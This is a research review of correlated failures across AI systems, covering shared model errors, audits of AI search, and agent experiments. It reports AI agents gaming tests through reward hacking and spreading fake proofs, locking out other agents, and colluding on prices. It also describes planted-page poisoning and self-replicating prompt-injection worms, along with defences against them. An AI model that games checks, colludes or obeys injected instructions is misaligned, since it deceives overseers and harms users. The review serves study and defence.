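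Spiro then looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' biases, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecast tended to move towards the models' view, but that view was often closer to the truth, and people would have moved towards the truth anyway as news came in. After allowing for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. However, the test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

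Spiro suggests that the models may instead have learned these biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT's release, human errors across five subject areas already resembled the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. The resemblance disappeared after its release, but with only five subject areas, the change could easily be due to chance.

### How much agreement is too much

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that studies of AI models have not allowed for shared mistakes that come from the questions themselves. Two students who have never met will still fail many of the same exam questions because some questions are hard, and they may even give the same wrong answers because some wrong answers are tempting. The objection carries some weight because Garg also worked on the study with Kim, and Raghavan on the hiring model with Kleinberg.

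The chance level of one third assumes that all wrong answers are equally attractive. If about three-quarters of the wrong answers to every question went to one tempting option, two models that chose independently would still pick the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Tempting wrong answers could therefore, in principle, account for the whole Helm result.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards using item response theory, a method from psychological testing in which the probability of a correct response depends on the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the analysis accounts for tempting wrong answers as well as hard questions. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, some excess agreement remained.

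This does not prove that the Helm models are independent. The method has to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so questions that fall in a blind spot shared by every model look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated, and their similarity appeared only after models from other companies were added. The paper also proves that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

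The Hugging Face result holds up better. The models on that leaderboard form two clusters, which correspond to who built them and what they were built from. Differences in subject skill do not explain the clusters, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some real monoculture exists there.

The agreement between at least one pair of models on Helm is also hard to explain by question difficulty. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 3,100 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of them, so a customer who bought both for diversity would have got almost none. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

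The objection applies more strongly to Spiro's correlations, because every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 30% and 60% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, since only the outcome changes between questions. Spiro says that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions. The correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the models are unusually alike, though they may well be.

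If two models both fail on hard questions, consulting the second gives no protection there, whatever the reason for the shared failure. The reason matters more when choosing a remedy. A model with different training may avoid an error that comes from shared training, but it will not help with a question that is too hard for any current model.

### What can be repaired

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how to keep several models from failing together when they must all learn from the same dataset. It studies the probability that all k models get the same case wrong. The work is purely mathematical and covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan.

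Some errors come from random choices that the computer makes during training. Training more models on the same data, with fresh random choices each time, can repair these. Let q be the probability that one model gets a particular case wrong, and let ρ measure how often its answer would change if it had learned from a different sample with the same random choices. For most samples, the probability that all k models fail is then at most:

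(2q + √ρ)^k

If q is 0.1 and ρ is 0.01, the limit is 2.7% for three models and 0.24% for five. The limit holds for at least 90% of the samples the models might have learned from.

Extra training runs cannot make up for missing data. If a bank's records include nobody from some small group of creditworthy people, every model the bank trains may reject that group. A group that makes up a share p of the population is missing from a random sample of N people with probability (1 − p)^N. For a group that makes up one in a thousand people, that probability is 37% with 1,000 records and less than 1% with 5,000. If the bank cannot get more data, training each model on a separate part of its existing data can still help. Each model may be less accurate, but the models are less likely to fail on the same case.

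A flaw in a shared base model is just as hard to remove. Adjusting each product separately does not generally fix a flaw they all inherited, so buying from three companies does little to prevent shared mistakes if all three started from the same model.

### Wrong answers and simultaneous failures

A correlation between test errors cannot be used as an estimate of beta, the fraction of failures with a shared cause, because none of these studies observed AI services failing at the same time. A power cut can stop just one of two models that make identical mistakes if they run in different data centres, and models with unrelated mistakes can go down together because they rent computers from the same cloud company.

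Shared mistakes cause simultaneous failures only if many systems receive similar inputs at about the same time. In everyday use they mostly do not. One customer asks about kettles while another asks about tax, so even identical models make errors at different times. A big news story can lead many systems to receive similar inputs at once, as can a false web page that many assistants read. An attacker can also cause this deliberately by finding an input that fools several models and sending it to all of them. Average agreement over thousands of exam questions is a poor guide to how many models would fail on that one input.

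However, AI products differ in more than their models. Two assistants built on the same model can have different instructions, filters and sources of information, much like the computers that escaped the Storm worm despite running the same operating system as its victims. The leaderboard tests left these out. To find out how much protection these differences give, researchers would have to send the same input to finished products and see whether they make the same mistakes.

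## Audits of AI search and its effect on the web it draws on

Researchers can test AI search engines without access to the AI models inside them. In an audit, they put many questions to one or more engines and record the answers and the pages cited. The audits from 2026 measure how much the engines' sources overlap, how faithfully the answers follow those sources, and how easily false pages end up among the sources.

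### How an AI search answer is made

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, describe the usual sequence. Something can go wrong at every step.

1. A language model rewrites the question as one or more search queries. A poor rewrite looks for the wrong thing.
2. A search system finds pages that match. The best page may be missing because its publisher blocks AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. False material that somebody has planted also enters here.
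3. A ranking program scores the pages for relevance and credibility, and only some go further. It may mistake a joke or an advertisement for a reliable source.
4. A language model writes an answer from the remaining pages. It can misread them or add something it picked up in training.
5. The answer appears with links to its sources. A link may lead to a page that does not contain the claim.

In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, one of Google's AI Overviews listed Paul as the winner. It cited several pages, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained this claim. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) came across the answer during their audit for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. Someone looking at a list of links might have noticed the account's name or remembered that the match had not started.

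### Which pages the answers draw on

Estimates of how often AI Overviews appear range from 14% to 97% of searches, mainly because the audits used different searches. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, about half of them on sport. Overviews appeared on 13.7% of these searches, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Grossman and colleagues found overviews on 51.5% of a sample of real searches in December 2025. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) found them on 97% of 499 English queries that people had typed into Bing.

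Different AI search engines mostly cite different pages. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and its chatbot Gemini, using 7,439 queries for which all three returned sources. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini, even though Google makes both. The ordinary results of Google and Bing had even less in common, so low overlap is not unique to AI.

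This variety should limit the damage from any one bad page, but engines can give similar answers from different pages. Li and colleagues ran 500 queries on Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu, in English and in machine-translated Chinese. Only 23% of the websites in Baidu's Chinese overviews also appeared in Google's Chinese overviews, yet the answers had a median similarity of 0.81 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Some of that similarity is inevitable because both answers address the same query. The measure also does not assess whether either answer is right.

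The sources also change from one search to the next. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same 100 queries twice at the same time, the average overlap in sources between the two runs was 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini, compared with 0.78 for ordinary results. Small edits such as changing "what is" to "what's" reduced the overlap further for AI Overviews, and when the sources changed, the wording of the answer tended to change too. A mistake that appears in only some answers reaches fewer people, although it is also harder to reproduce and correct.

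A few websites can still become single points of failure for AI search answers. The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated an engine's citations are. It is 0 if the engine cites every site equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all citations go to one site. Li and colleagues calculated 0.895 for Baidu's Chinese overviews and 0.500 for Google's. One site supplied 27.1% of the sources in Baidu's overviews, compared with 6.6% for the top site in Google's. Baidu owns most of the sites its overviews cite most often. The researchers searched from Milan, so users in China may see different sources.

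Liu and colleagues found a similar range across ten AI search platforms. The 20 most-cited sites received 70.8% of the citations on Wenxin, Baidu's AI assistant, but 20.5% on the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. Google's AI search and xAI's chatbot Grok shared eight of their ten most-cited sites, and Reddit came first on both. A false claim that spreads on Reddit could therefore reach the users of two competing products.

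AI search does not always narrow the range of sources, though. Xu and colleagues found that the five most common sites supplied 20% of the citations in Google's AI Overviews but 47% of the links on the first page of its ordinary results.

### How reliable the sources and answers are

Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1, using a published index that combines ratings from experts and the public. Reuters scores 1 and Facebook about 0.4. The pages that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the links on the first page of ordinary results.

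This comparison favors AI Overviews because it covers the whole first page of results, which people rarely read in full. For queries where the top link had a score, that link averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the overview's sources. The top five links scored almost the same as the overview's sources, and AI Overviews scored higher only when the comparison included links further down, many of which lead to social media. The index also left out about 40% of the overviews' sources and half of the ordinary links. Someone who reads the top few results carefully probably gets sources about as good as those behind an AI Overview.

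An AI overview can be inaccurate even when its sources are good. Xu and colleagues used an AI model to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 separate claims and check each claim against the pages its overview cited. By this check, 11.0% of the claims were unsupported. For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the fact, for 2.7% a cited page contradicted it, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with one another. Overviews averaged about 1.4 unsupported claims each, although 42% had none.

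An unsupported claim may still be true. Temperatures in weather answers, for example, had often changed by the time the researchers saved the cited page. The researchers also did not collect the text of social media posts, which may have supported some of these claims. If those posts supported every such claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. The AI model's verdicts seem reliable, since two people who reviewed 100 of them agreed with 98.

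The share of unsupported claims had little relation to the credibility of the sources, so Google could cite only excellent websites and still publish answers that those websites do not support. The contradicted claims are the most troubling, because the correct information was on a page that the overview cited, and someone who reads only the overview cannot tell that the claim is wrong.

### Sources that AI wrote

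Some of the pages that AI search cites are written by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity. The four cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share was 28% for Copilot and 7% for ChatGPT.

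The true share is probably higher, because Pangram missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, about 23% of the cited pages were AI-generated. This estimate is rough, because the 105 articles came from only seven websites and some may have had human authors. False alarms are a smaller concern. Pangram raised none on 200 texts that people had written before 2022, so its false-alarm rate on similar material is unlikely to exceed about 1.5%.

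AI-written pages are not always wrong. Some that Pangram flagged were on government websites, and the writers may have used AI only to improve their English. A bigger problem is that such pages can make one source look like several. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) imitates content farms, which mass-produce pages to attract search traffic, by having an AI model merge randomly selected top search results into 20 new articles per query. If one of the original pages contains a mistake, several of the new articles may repeat it. An AI search engine that cites three articles with the same mistake will appear to have three sources for the claim when it has only one.

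The AI-generated pages are also spread across many websites. The 25 most-cited websites in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit accounted for 23.8% of all citations but only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. A search company that manually reviewed only its most-cited websites could therefore miss nearly all of the AI-generated pages.

### Planting false pages

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether the same false material can mislead many finished AI search products. They published 27 articles on websites that accept posts from the public, then questioned ten AI search platforms for a week. Nine articles described a concept the researchers had made up, nine described a made-up product, and nine argued for an opinion on a subject people already discussed. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer.

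| Topic of the articles | Platforms that cited them within a week | Answers citing them, from the first citation on | Answers repeating their content, from the first citation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages in the table leave out platforms that never cited the articles and the days before a platform's first citation. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated its content. A citation therefore does not show that the false material shaped the answer. Perplexity, for example, kept citing the articles about the made-up concept but never repeated their distinctive content.

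The made-up concept provides the clearest evidence so far that different AI products can take in the same falsehood at about the same time. But it was also the easiest case, because nothing else had been written about it. On topics that others had already written about, seven of the ten platforms did not use the planted articles.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, studied data voids, which are topics with little coverage on the web. They published one page on each of 56 such topics and then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page or its content appeared in 31% of 504 responses. The rate was 56% for pages on well-established websites and 29% for pages on newer sites that the researchers had submitted to search engines. Pages on new sites that the researchers left for search engines to find never appeared.

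Only 27% of the responses that used or cited a planted page warned that the information might be unreliable. The share was 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones, but asking sceptically did not reliably keep the planted page out of the answer.

These tests are harder on AI search than everyday use, because the questions contained unusual terms from the planted pages. They show what happens after someone is persuaded to look up such a term, but they don't measure how often people are persuaded to do so. An ordinary search for the same term would presumably have found the same page. Guerra and colleagues argue that a list of odd or unfamiliar websites would at least have made the reader wary, whereas a fluent answer hides how odd or unfamiliar its sources are.

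Businesses already sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues paid one company $14 to promote a fabricated research topic, and an AI search platform cited one of the company's posts within an hour. A single purchase does not show how often such services succeed.

The best-known political campaign is the Pravda network, which the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a language model, cites estimates that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 across more than 190 websites, apparently to get into AI training data rather than reach human readers. The model's developers removed the network's sites from their own training data. The paper also cites an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of responses.

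A later study found much less disinformation. For *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked narratives. According to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025), 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues attributed these references to gaps in the available information, not to successful manipulation of the models. The two audits used different prompts and a different set of chatbots, so neither audit's figures apply to chatbots in general. But the lower rate in the later study fits the experiments with planted pages, in which false material did best where it had little competition.

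Whether AI makes things worse depends on what people would have found without it. The broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested this with false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and they reach people who never chose to ask an AI.

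### What audits cannot see

An audit records only what AI search displays, so the 11% of claims without support cannot be converted into a number of misled readers. Someone may ignore a false answer, check it, or repeat it to friends. AI search may still affect beliefs, since Xu and colleagues cite an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and support for policies.

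Auditors also cannot see the steps between the question and the answer. If a good page is missing, they cannot tell whether the search system never found it or the ranking program rejected it. Letting in more crawlers might help if the page was never found, but not if it was rejected.

### Fewer readers and more crawlers

AI search may be reducing traffic to the websites it depends on. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. They also cite an estimate by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan that the overviews cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. In a mid-2025 survey of premium publishers, visits from Google Search had fallen by a median of 10% from a year earlier. The survey did not isolate the effect of AI, so the experiment is better evidence of cause.

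In Xu and colleagues' audit, at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited carried display advertising, which earns money only when someone opens the page. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but it relies on visitors becoming editors and donors.

Meanwhile, crawlers use a website's servers without bringing in advertising income. In a hypothetical example, a site delivers a million pages a month, 600,000 to people and 400,000 to bots. If human visits fall by 15% and bot visits rise by 25%, the site delivers 510,000 pages to people and 500,000 to bots. Its servers are slightly busier, but its advertising income has fallen by 15%. It is uncertain how closely this resembles a real website, because Cloudflare's figure for automated requests includes every kind of bot and the audits of AI search did not measure the load on publishers' servers.

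Publishers can block the crawlers, but they may become less visible in search. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, including the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*. All of them had used a setting called Google-Extended to keep their content out of Gemini. AI Overviews also cited sites using this setting less often than ordinary search did, even though the setting does not apply to overviews. During Xu and colleagues' audit, publishers could keep their pages out of AI Overviews only through controls that also restricted how they appeared in ordinary search.

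If the best publishers leave or go out of business, AI search will have to rely more on whoever remains. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites with misinformation do. Xu and colleagues describe a possible loop in which worse sources lead to worse answers and weaken the incentive to do original reporting. There is good evidence only for the first part of this loop, that AI Overviews reduce clicks. The audits did not follow publishers long enough to see whether they produced less original work, or whether the answers then got worse.

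### When AI learns from its own mistakes

In a second loop, an AI system publishes a mistake, people repeat it online, and a later AI system learns from what they wrote. AI search can complete this loop quickly because it can use new web pages without a new model being trained. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the platforms that cited the planted material took between one and just over five days to do so.

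Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, analyse when such a loop would get out of control. Their mathematical model follows two quantities, the average distortion in what people believe, E, and the distortion in what the AI produces, Q. Distortion means distance from the truth. In each round, people pass information to one another and take in some from the AI, and then the AI retrains on what people now say. With a dash for the value in the next round:

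E′ = mE + bQ

Q′ = (1 − γ)E + γQ

Here γ is the share of older data in the AI's training, and m and b depend on four other numbers:

m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α

b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ)

People get a share μ of their information from AI. Distortion grows by a factor α as people pass it on, and checking or forgetting removes a part δ of it. A filter removes a part κ of the AI's distortion before people see it.

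After enough rounds, E and Q settle into a fixed ratio, and every further round multiplies both by the same number, the spectral radius. If it is below 1, distortion fades. If it is above 1, distortion keeps growing, however small it was at the start. The boundary is at m + b = 1. Retraining more heavily on recent data changes how fast distortion grows or fades but does not move the boundary.

Suppose sharing multiplies distortion by 1.3, checking removes 10% of it, people get 40% of their information from AI, and there is no filter. Then m is 0.702 and b is 0.36. Their sum is 1.062, which is above 1, so distortion grows. If half of the AI's training data is old, the spectral radius is 1.037, and distortion doubles about every 19 rounds. A filter that removes 30% of the AI's distortion lowers b to 0.252 and the sum to 0.954. This reduces the spectral radius to 0.970, and distortion halves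 about every 23 rounds. To stop the growth, a filter must remove at least about 17% of the AI's distortion.

Without any AI, distortion in this example would grow faster, by 17% a round, because sharing multiplies it by 1.3 and checking removes only a tenth. AI is therefore not the cause of the growth. The same is true throughout Bos and Bosi's model, because distortion can grow only if α(1 − δ) is greater than 1, meaning people would amplify it without AI.

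This undercuts one of the paper's main conclusions, that greater reliance on AI calls for stronger filtering if the human network is stable without AI. In that case, Bos and Bosi's formula never requires any filtering. Where filtering is necessary, the formula requires less of it as reliance on AI grows. With the numbers above, the filter has to remove 64% of the AI's distortion if people get 20% of their information from AI, but only 17% if they get 40%.

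The reason is that the model applies the multiplier α only to what people hear from one another. It does not apply α to information straight from the AI, so more AI means less amplified rumour. The assumption that AI answers are not amplified is doubtful, since a content farm can turn one mistaken answer into 20 new pages. AI could destabilise a healthy network only if it put out more distortion than it took in, which the model does not allow.

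Distortion can do harm even if it stops growing. Bos and Bosi also consider an AI that does not retrain and whose error stays constant. In the example above, the distortion in people's beliefs would then settle at 1.2 times the AI's error without a filter and 0.85 times with the 30% filter. This steady level may be a better guide to AI search than runaway growth, but the paper is theoretical and estimates none of these numbers from real data.

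Bos and Bosi show that when a small group of platforms or accounts has most of the influence, filtering that group reduces the risk more than spreading the same effort evenly. Concentrated sources are therefore easier to protect, even though a mistake in one of them spreads further. Checking 20 websites would cover most of what Wenxin cites, but the same effort would do little about the AI-written pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos found, which were spread over 1,754 websites, two-thirds of them with only one such page.

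## Experiments on how compromise and misconduct spread among AI agents

AI agents can spread compromise and misconduct directly to one another because they read each other's messages and often work in the same files. A false web page can also mislead several AI search engines, but each engine has to find the page for itself.

Many agents can edit the files that hold their notes and settings, which their software reloads at every start. A prompt injection that gets an agent to change its settings can therefore affect it long after the conversation ends, and the agent may send the same text to other agents. Zha and Wang (2026) argue in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that for such agents, reading can be more dangerous than writing. A malicious note in a file has no effect until the agent rereads it, but then it can influence everything the agent has permission to do.

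### When a compromise keeps spreading

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. For agents it can be written as:

R = c × p × d

Here c is the number of other agents that an infected agent contacts per day, p is the probability that one contact passes on the infection, and d is the number of days before somebody detects and removes the infection. The outbreak tends to grow if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

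Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an infected agent contacts six others a day, has a 10% chance of infecting each one, and goes unnoticed for three days. R is then 6 × 0.1 × 3, or 1.8. One infected agent leads on average to 1.8 more, those lead to 3.2, and the fifth generation has about 19 infected agents.

Now suppose that better monitoring finds each infected agent after one day. R falls to 0.6, and the whole outbreak averages only 2.5 agents, including the first, even though the agents are as easy to infect as before and contact each other just as often. Cutting their contacts from six a day to two would have had the same effect on R.

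R is an average, so even at 1.8, about a quarter of outbreaks would die out by chance if every contact were with a new agent. R also falls as an outbreak grows, because more of the agents that an infected agent meets are already infected.

### Worms on agent frameworks

A worm is an attack that copies itself from one system to the next without further help from the attacker. Researchers had built worms for language models before 2026, but in simple settings. Morris II spread self-copying prompts between email assistants, and Lee and Tiwari (2024) introduced Prompt Infection, in which a malicious prompt copies itself across connected agents.

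The largest of the 2026 worm experiments used OpenClaw, an open-source program with more than 40,000 active installations that runs personal AI agents. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran several unmodified copies of it on one isolated computer, where the agents could communicate only through a simulated chat channel. They tested five AI models, three kinds of harmful action and three entry routes: a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and a direct message. They ran each combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials in all. A trial counted as a success only if the worm saved itself in the agent's settings, carried out its action after a restart and sent itself onwards.

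The worm succeeded in 63% of trials. The rate ranged from 40% for the most resistant model, Kimi-K2.5, to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Add-ons were the most effective route, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% within three attempts.

In a separate test of chains of up to five hops, the worm travelled an average of 4.8 hops as an add-on and 3.0 as a direct message. Each model that passed on the message reworded it slightly, which gradually weakened the instructions.

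Zhang and colleagues then tried several defences on four of the models. Written safety rules in the agent's own settings lowered the success rate from 65% to between 55% and 37%, depending on how specific the rules were. OpenClaw's built-in controls worked outside the language model, and their results differed sharply:

| Control | Worm saved itself | Worm carried out its action | Worm sent itself onwards |
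|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limits on which commands the agent can run | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting the commands agents could run stopped the worm's harmful action, but the agents still carried the worm and could pass it on. An owner who checked only for damage would have missed the infection. The sandbox, a sealed workspace whose contents are deleted after each session, broke the cycle of infection because the worm could no longer change the agent's permanent settings.

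Hardly anyone seems to use the sandbox. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for OpenClaw settings files. They found 14 active deployments and 36 backups, and the sandbox was off in all of them. Most of the backups did require a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't protect against a malicious message in a chat the agent has already joined. People who publish their settings may be unusually careless, and even a random sample of 14 deployments could easily miss a control that one in ten used.

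An adapted version of the worm also worked on Hermes Agent, a framework written separately from OpenClaw. It succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw with the same model and a similar route. Hermes scans add-ons for dangerous commands and loads their full text only when needed, which slowed the worm without stopping it.

Zha and Wang reported a worm that travelled three hops within each of three frameworks, and from one framework to another, with no human action after the first message. Switching off messaging stopped the spread, although the first agent stayed infected. Many agents check for work on a schedule, and the worm moved on each time they did, so its speed depended mainly on how often they checked. Zha and Wang tested only two older models and gave no trial counts, so their results show that a worm can cross between frameworks but not how often it would.

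### Ideas that agents pass on

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied goals and beliefs that spread because the agents that adopt them try to persuade others. In one experiment, agents talked briefly in pairs, then forgot the conversation except for what they had saved in files. The first agent started with the idea in its settings and infected 61% of the agents it met. Most later carriers saved the idea in their settings and infected 55% of the agents they met. About one in eight saved it elsewhere and infected only 17%.

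The average for later carriers was therefore about 50%, so such an idea would keep spreading if each carrier met more than two new agents before somebody removed it. Ideas sometimes changed as they spread, however. After several retellings, one message about American dominance became a remark about the importance of Linux.

A model's general ability did not predict how well it resisted infection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the idea from its own settings and warned the other agent, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with other work to do spread the ideas less, often because they got distracted and forgot.

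A one-paragraph warning to agents about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all transmission. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried more than 150 messages designed to defeat the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread past the first hop. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean up its settings.

This is hard to reconcile with AgentWorm, which still succeeded 37% of the time against the strictest written rules. The two teams used different models and different warnings. The successful warning told agents to refuse any request that they do something and pass the request on, and every worm has to include such a request. The rules tested against AgentWorm covered untrusted content and changes to settings. Neither team tested the other's warning, so it is unclear whether the wording or the models made the difference.

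*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied biases that pass between agents through text with no apparent connection to the bias. A warning of either kind would probably not stop this spread, because the text contains no request that an agent could refuse.

### Cheating that agents copy

Misconduct can also spread without a planted instruction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 experiments, each with a plan fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in.

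The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Part of this gap could arise because some problems make any agent more likely to cheat. But Vaid also ran an experiment that controlled what was in the record, and adding a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

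The starting rate was high, at 44%, because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That statement alone led many agents to cheat before they had seen any other agent do it.

Rejecting cheats did not fully stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a working method, while a rejection removes the permission but leaves the method visible.

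Warnings from honest agents worked best before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

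The planted cheater cannot have caused all of this cheating. It had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents studied in each network, yet 11% cheated in the first round after it did. In another experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test was enough to make 14% of agents cheat, which may explain the difference. The spread also depended heavily on the task. Some networks worked on a second problem, and none of their 3,055 agents cheated. If the 2% figure includes these agents, the gap between 44% and 2% overstates the influence of neighbours.

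Copied cheating poses a different defence problem from a worm, which carries an instruction that a filter can look for or an agent can refuse. In Vaid's experiments, the agents saw only a colleague's code and its label. Every cheat in the first experiment was newly written, so a search for copied text would have found nothing. Adding a message from the cheater recommending the method made no difference.

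Copied cheating may also be easier to get rid of than a worm. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the worm was still in the agent's settings after five restarts in all 90 trials. Vaid's agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen an accepted cheat. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

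Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, a company may not be able to solve the problem by choosing the right brand. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, according to Vaid's account of the results. Hu and colleagues also found that agents based on small models could lead stronger ones to cheat.

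Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but agents can also start and spread a cheat on their own. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures and forbade cheating. About 14% cheated, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The technology site tbreak reports that one agent found a hole in the proof checker, after which fake proofs of the remaining problems spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes and complained, but Vaid notes that they lacked the tools to stop the spread.

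### Failures of coordination

Agents can cause trouble together even when none of them is compromised or cheating. Anderson distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. The clearest examples of all three come from Anthropic's experiments on its own models.

Miscoordination happens when agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to share a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. Unable to communicate with each other, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The overload began with every agent making the same reasonable-looking choice, without any component breaking first. Copies of one model are prone to making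 the same choice. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their working copy of a project the same name.

Conflict arises when the agents' goals are incompatible. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. The agents treated each other's work as deliberate interference. They locked each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down each other's work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled. Even the more capable models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, by which time a real service could have been down for an hour or more.

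In collusion, agents cooperate at the expense of somebody else. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods with identical wholesale prices, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Such collusion would make buyers pay more, but it would never appear in a record of outages because every service would be working normally.

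### From test beds to real networks

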